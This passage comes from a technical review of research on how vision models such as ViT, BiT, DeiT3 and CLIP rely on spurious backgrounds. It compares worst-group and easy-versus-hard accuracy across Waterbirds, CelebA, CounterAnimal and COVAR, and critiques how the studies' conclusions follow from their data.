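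The benefit of size depends on the pre-training data. In all four families, the largest network does best when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but with ImageNet-1k the middle-sized network does best, though sometimes by a fraction of a point.

The original ViT did better still. Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/16 reached 89.3% accuracy in the worst group, against 80.5% for BiT R50x3, which has more than twice as many parameters. ViT-S/16 reached 85.5%. But the tiny version, ViT-Ti/16, reached 71.7%, less than any of the three BiT networks with the same pre-training data. It was also the only one of these six models that could not fit all its training images.

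### The recipe again

In the first version of their study, from 2022, Ghosal and colleagues used the original DeiT instead of DeiT3 for the transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. These networks scored between 41.8% and 46.7% in the worst group, far below the 60% to 65% that BiT scored with the same pre-training data. They concluded that transformers are much less robust than convolutional networks when the pre-training dataset is small.

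That conclusion does not hold for DeiT3. DeiT-B and DeiT3-B are nearly identical in architecture and parameter count, and both were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, but DeiT3-B scores 69.6% on the worst group and DeiT-B scores 44.6%. This 25-point difference is about twice the gain DeiT3-B gets from pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and it most likely comes from the pre-training recipe. The journal version states only that both transformers and convolutional networks have limited robustness after pre-training on small datasets.

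Augmentation during fine-tuning can matter even more. The newer recipes for torchvision's networks changed many settings at once, so the effect of CutMix alone was unclear. Ghosal and colleagues tested it separately on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Adding CutMix raised the worst-group accuracy of DeiT3-S from 76.2% to 77.6%, but lowered that of BiT R50x1 from 75.1% to 40.8%. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, raised worst-group accuracy for both networks, by 5.0 and 3.6 points respectively.

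CutMix may hurt here because it can combine one picture's background with another's bird under a mixed label. The transformer may have coped better with such pictures because its pre-training involved heavy augmentation. Whatever the reason, using one augmentation recipe for both networks could have produced a gap of almost 37 points between "transformers" and "convolutional networks".

### Learning from 56 pictures

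All the networks in the table got 100% of their training pictures right, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The differences in worst-group accuracy must therefore come from how well they handle new pictures. Ghosal and colleagues argue that large-scale pre-training helps networks generalise from the few counterexamples.

Two of their experiments support this. In the first, they froze the pre-trained weights and trained only a linear probe. ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 then tied at 68.3% worst-group accuracy, so the transformer's lead of almost 9 points appeared only when fine-tuning could change the whole network. But the tie may understate the quality of the transformer's features, because its probe received only 768 numbers per picture, compared with 6,144 for BiT's, and could not fit all the counterexamples in the training set.

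The second experiment shrank the training set to a quarter and then a tenth of its original size, keeping the four groups in the same proportions. This left 13 and then 5 images of waterbirds on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks with ImageNet-21k weights.

| Network | 56 waterbirds on land | 13 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B | 82.5 | 71.7 | 60.6 |
| DeiT3-S | 76.2 | 63.7 | 54.9 |
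| BiT R50x3 | 80.5 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| BiT R50x1 | 75.1 | 63.1 | 49.3 |

Each network loses more than 20 points, although average accuracy stays above 80%. DeiT3-B leads BiT R50x3 by more on the two smaller sets than on the full one. When only waterbirds on land were removed, BiT R50x1 fell close to chance with 90% of them gone, and ViT-S/16 held up better.

Without pre-training, counterexamples don't help much either. ViT and BiT networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds memorised all the training images but classified no more than 10% of the worst group correctly.

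The explanation is plausible, but once every network fits the counterexamples perfectly, saying that one "generalises better from them" mostly restates the test result. One possible cause is that ImageNet-21k labels many more kinds of bird than ImageNet-1k, so networks pre-trained on it may start with better features for telling birds apart and need fewer examples to learn to rely on the bird. This would fit Neuhaus and colleagues' explanation of why a "bird feeder" label helps with hummingbirds. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k without its bird classes would test this possibility.

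Ghosal and colleagues also conclude that global attention matters for robustness. In a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, patches across the image attend most strongly to the bird's beak, claws and feathers. When the team restricted each patch's attention to its neighbours at test time, worst-group accuracy fell steadily. But the network had never trained under that restriction, which might alone explain the drop. Swin, which trains with attention inside small windows, reaches 87.5% worst-group accuracy, within 2 points of ViT-B/16.

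### Grey hair and coloured digits

The other two datasets have a different kind of cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise grey hair and the cue is gender, since 80% of the grey-haired people in the training set are men. ViT-B/16 is 94.1% accurate in the worst group and BiT R50x3 is 89.8% accurate, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k helps less here. Compared with pre-training on ImageNet-1k, DeiT3 gains 2.9 to 6.5 points and BiT gains 1.5 to 4.9. BiT's improvement is marginal only for R50x3, although Ghosal and colleagues describe it as marginal in general. The two smaller BiT networks gain more than the two smaller DeiT3 networks. A smaller benefit would make sense if networks learn more about birds than about hair from ImageNet-21k.

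In the third dataset, the digits 0 and 1 appear in white on backgrounds whose colour indicates the correct digit 90% of the time. ViT-B/16 never changed its answer when the backgrounds changed to random new colours. However, all the models did worse with black digits on a white background, so even a near-perfect result on this task depended on the colours used in the test.

### CLIP without fine-tuning

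In *zero-shot* classification, CLIP gives each picture the class name that fits it best, without any training on the task. Păduraru and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder used in the peafowl test. Accuracy averaged 84.2% but was only 35.2% in the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

CLIP never trained on the lopsided training set, so that set can't be the cause. The association may come from CLIP's web images, in which ducks mostly appear on water. It may also come from the wording, since "waterbird" contains "water" and a picture of a lake may match it whatever the bird. Adding suspected cues like "in the forest" to the prompts raised worst-group accuracy to 50.3% and average accuracy to 86.3%. The image encoder didn't change, so some of the failure came from how the prompts used its output.

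*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a much better result from another zero-shot test of OpenAI's CLIP on the same dataset. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water, 70.1% of waterbirds on land, and more than 90% of landbirds on either background. Its worst-group accuracy was about twice the 35.2% that Păduraru and colleagues found, so their figure isn't a fixed property of CLIP. The encoder or the prompts may have differed between the two tests.

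A similar failure occurs with other animals. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP has to tell spiders from crabs and correctly identifies only about 42% of the spiders pictured on a beach.

The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was trained on 240 counterexamples and CLIP on none, so the gap between their scores (89.3% and 35.2%) doesn't show that labelled pre-training beats web pre-training. Păduraru and colleagues also trained linear probes on CLIP's embeddings after removing both small groups, so that the background always matched the bird. These probes averaged 43.2% in the worst group. Discouraging the probe from linking either class to the cues the team had found raised this to 57.9%, while doing the same with random phrases raised it only to 46.6%. Without counterexamples, a classifier needs some other signal that the background is irrelevant, and very large-scale pre-training didn't provide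 one here.

### Polar bears on grass

Unlike Waterbirds, which has composite images and only two classes, CounterAnimal uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. For each animal, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* compares photographs in two settings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The paper's first version had its research question as the title, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*

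The researchers collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested the photographs on a selection model, a CLIP ViT-B/32 pre-trained on the 400 million captioned web images in the open LAION-400M collection. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal kept, photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the *easy* group (7,174 in total) and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the *hard* group (5,926). The selection model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

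The table shows zero-shot accuracy with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web collections filtered more strictly than the LAION sets.

| Image encoder | Pre-training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selection model) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
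| ResNet-50x4 | OpenAI | 70.0 | 49.1 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
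| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Larger models have smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images lowers the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Better filtering lowers it much more. ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B has a smaller drop than the far larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

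Size and filtering also raise accuracy on the easy photographs, which may explain the smaller drops. Three encoders are about 85% to 86% accurate on the easy group. Accuracy drops by 14.4 points for ViT-B/16 with DFN-2B, 15.1 points for ViT-L/14 with OpenAI's data, and 12.6 points for ViT-H/14 with LAION-2B. At equal accuracy on the easy group, most of the differences between drops disappear, as they did among the classifiers in Li's test.

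OpenAI's encoders allow a rough comparison of architectures trained on the same web data. Accuracy drops by 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 and by 21.0 for the convolutional ResNet-50x4, but ViT-B/16 is also 3 points more accurate on the easy group. ViT-B/32 does worse than the ResNet, but it may be at a disadvantage because it shares its architecture with the selection model.

### CLIP against ImageNet models

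The team also tested ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch and found that they lose less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models do. They take this as evidence that CLIP doesn't always generalise better, although earlier tests had suggested that it does. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

The first is the model used to select the photographs, whose drop is 30.2 points. Encoders with the same architecture but different pre-training data drop by 22 to 24 points, so about 6 to 8 points seem to be specific to the selection model. The remaining drop can't be a quirk of that model, because it appears in every CLIP encoder tested. But some of it may come from weaknesses that CLIP models share and ImageNet classifiers don't, since the team looked only for CLIP's weaknesses. They did this deliberately, because earlier tests had drawn on the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They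 also argue that their procedure can find the weaknesses of other models. If so, a version built with a ResNet-50 might show larger drops for ImageNet classifiers than for CLIP models.

The second is that the ImageNet classifiers had trained on about 1,300 labelled photographs of each of these animals, while CLIP was given only the animal's name. ImageNet's name for the polar bear is "ice bear", which few people use in captions. An ImageNet classifier may do better on polar bears on grass because it learned what the bear looks like from labelled examples, rather than because web images taught CLIP a stronger link between the bear and snow. Fine-tuning the CLIP encoders on ImageNet before the test would help separate these two explanations.

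*From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. It tests CLIP models partly on 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet classifiers, and finds CLIP more robust to spurious context than linear classifiers. CLIP's weak points are ambiguous names, such as "crane", and text inside pictures. The difference between the two results seems to come from choosing cues from one kind of model and then testing another, rather than from a real contradiction.

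### How much of the drop is due to the background?

The easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is standing, so the bird's shape also changes. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out which errors the background causes.

The method groups a picture's patches into clusters of similar content, such as bird, water and sky. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time and measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class falls. If the most influential regions lie mostly outside the animal, the error counts as background-driven.

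On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones are background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. By this measure, background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, are far more common.

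This probably understates the role of the background. If a network can barely tell two species apart, a little grass or snow may decide its answer, even though most of the evidence for the wrong answer comes from the animal. The method would count that error as a confusion of species. It does show that the background can't explain the whole drop, and that photographs with matched poses would make a better test.

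Agarwal and colleagues therefore built their own test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, making 33,000 pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on these than on the originals. Its accuracy hardly changed for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others. Some of the loss may come from the editing, because the test has no control set in which the editing model redrew the usual background.

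The team compared 18 CLIP-style encoders, ten of which are in the table below. The last column shows background-driven errors as a percentage of all pictures, calculated by multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that were background-driven.

| Image encoder | Pre-training data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
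| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
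| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1 | 15.7 | 6.4 |

Larger encoders are more accurate than smaller ones but make background-driven errors about as often. This suggests that size helped on CounterAnimal mainly by making the encoders better at recognising animals.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data reduces reliance on the background, but their evidence is thin. Among the four ViT-L/14 encoders, the share of errors caused by the background is 15.7% with either filtered collection and about 17% with the others. The encoder trained on DFN-2B, which did well on CounterAnimal, is slightly less accurate on this test than the one trained on LAION-2B. Filtering therefore seems to help less when the test pictures include vehicles and other objects as well as animals, or when they weren't chosen based on CLIP's weaknesses.

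They also recommend smaller patches. For encoders trained on DataComp-1B, going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches cuts background-driven errors from 10.4% of pictures to 6.3%, but for those trained on OpenAI's data it makes no difference. Shrinking the objects roughly doubles the rate of background-driven errors for most encoders, and the encoder with smaller patches then has the lower rate in both comparisons.

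### One encoder, three objectives

CLIP models differ from ImageNet classifiers in their training objective as well as their data. The CounterAnimal paper gives a theoretical argument that training a model to match images with captions protects it no better against spurious cues than training it on ordinary labels, and the paper's experiments with artificial cues support this. It remains open whether a different way of learning from captions would help.

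Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, compared three. Each ViT-B/16 learned from the same 92 million captioned images, part of the DataComp collection, and trained on 819 million samples in total. Only the objective differed:

- *InfoNCE*, CLIP's objective, pulls the embeddings of a picture and its caption together and pushes the picture away from all the other captions in the batch.
- *SigLIP* treats each pairing of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no decision.
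- *LeVLJEPA* predicts the caption's embedding from the picture's, and the reverse. It uses only matching pairs, and a further term keeps the embeddings spread out so that they don't all become the same.

The team froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on the original ImageNet-9 photographs and tested it on the pasted ones.

| Objective | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
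|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to the background, since its accuracy drops the least between the original pictures and those with random-class backgrounds (17.2 points, against 18.1 and 18.7 for the other two models). But that drop includes the effect of pasting, which the background gap mostly removes. SigLIP's background gap is equal to LeVLJEPA's or slightly smaller. LeVLJEPA's advantage over SigLIP seems to come from losing less accuracy on composite images in general.

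All three background gaps are within about a point of one another. With roughly 4,000 pictures per condition and one training run per objective, differences this small could be due to chance. The objective had a much larger effect on zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from 42.5% for LeVLJEPA to 50.8% for SigLIP.

The choice of objective mattered more when the team connected the frozen encoders to language models and asked whether certain objects were in a picture. LeVLJEPA gave the most accurate answers with both language models, by 1.1 and 3.5 points over the next best. It also had the weakest tendency to answer yes. Mohammad and Younis found that this tendency can make a model report absent objects even when it doesn't rely on context, so LeVLJEPA's higher accuracy may have nothing to do with spurious context.

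Training without captions or labels can make a larger difference. It did for DINO in Kang and colleagues' patch-removal test, though mainly on photographs that all the compared networks classified correctly.

### What follows pre-training

Adapting a good pre-trained encoder to a new task can make it less robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on ImageNet photographs with and without the cues that usually accompany each class. After allowing for general accuracy, CLIP is considerably less robust when it classifies images with a linear layer trained on ImageNet than when it uses the class names. The encoder is the same in both cases, so the new layer must have learned to use the cues, much as the probe in the peafowl test learned to use firefighters.

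The 89 models also tend to have trouble with the same classes. The correlation between two models' class-by-class gaps averages 0.69, although the models differ widely in design and pre-training. Changing the pre-training data may therefore reduce the errors but leave them mostly in the same classes.

On this evidence, the most dependable improvement comes from pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, then fine-tuning the whole network on data with at least a few dozen counterexamples. The larger pre-training set helped all twelve architectures tested on Waterbirds, both convolutional and transformer, but even networks pre-trained on it did much worse in the worst group when there were few counterexamples. The largest network in each family was the best only when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. For CLIP models, better-filtered data and larger encoders raised accuracy in unusual settings,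 mostly by making the models more accurate overall. Adding more web images of the same quality helped little.

None of these experiments compares labelled and web pre-training under equal conditions. One way to do so with little compute would be to fine-tune a CLIP ViT-B/16 and an ImageNet-21k ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds with the same settings, using training sets that contain 56, 13 and 5 waterbirds on land.
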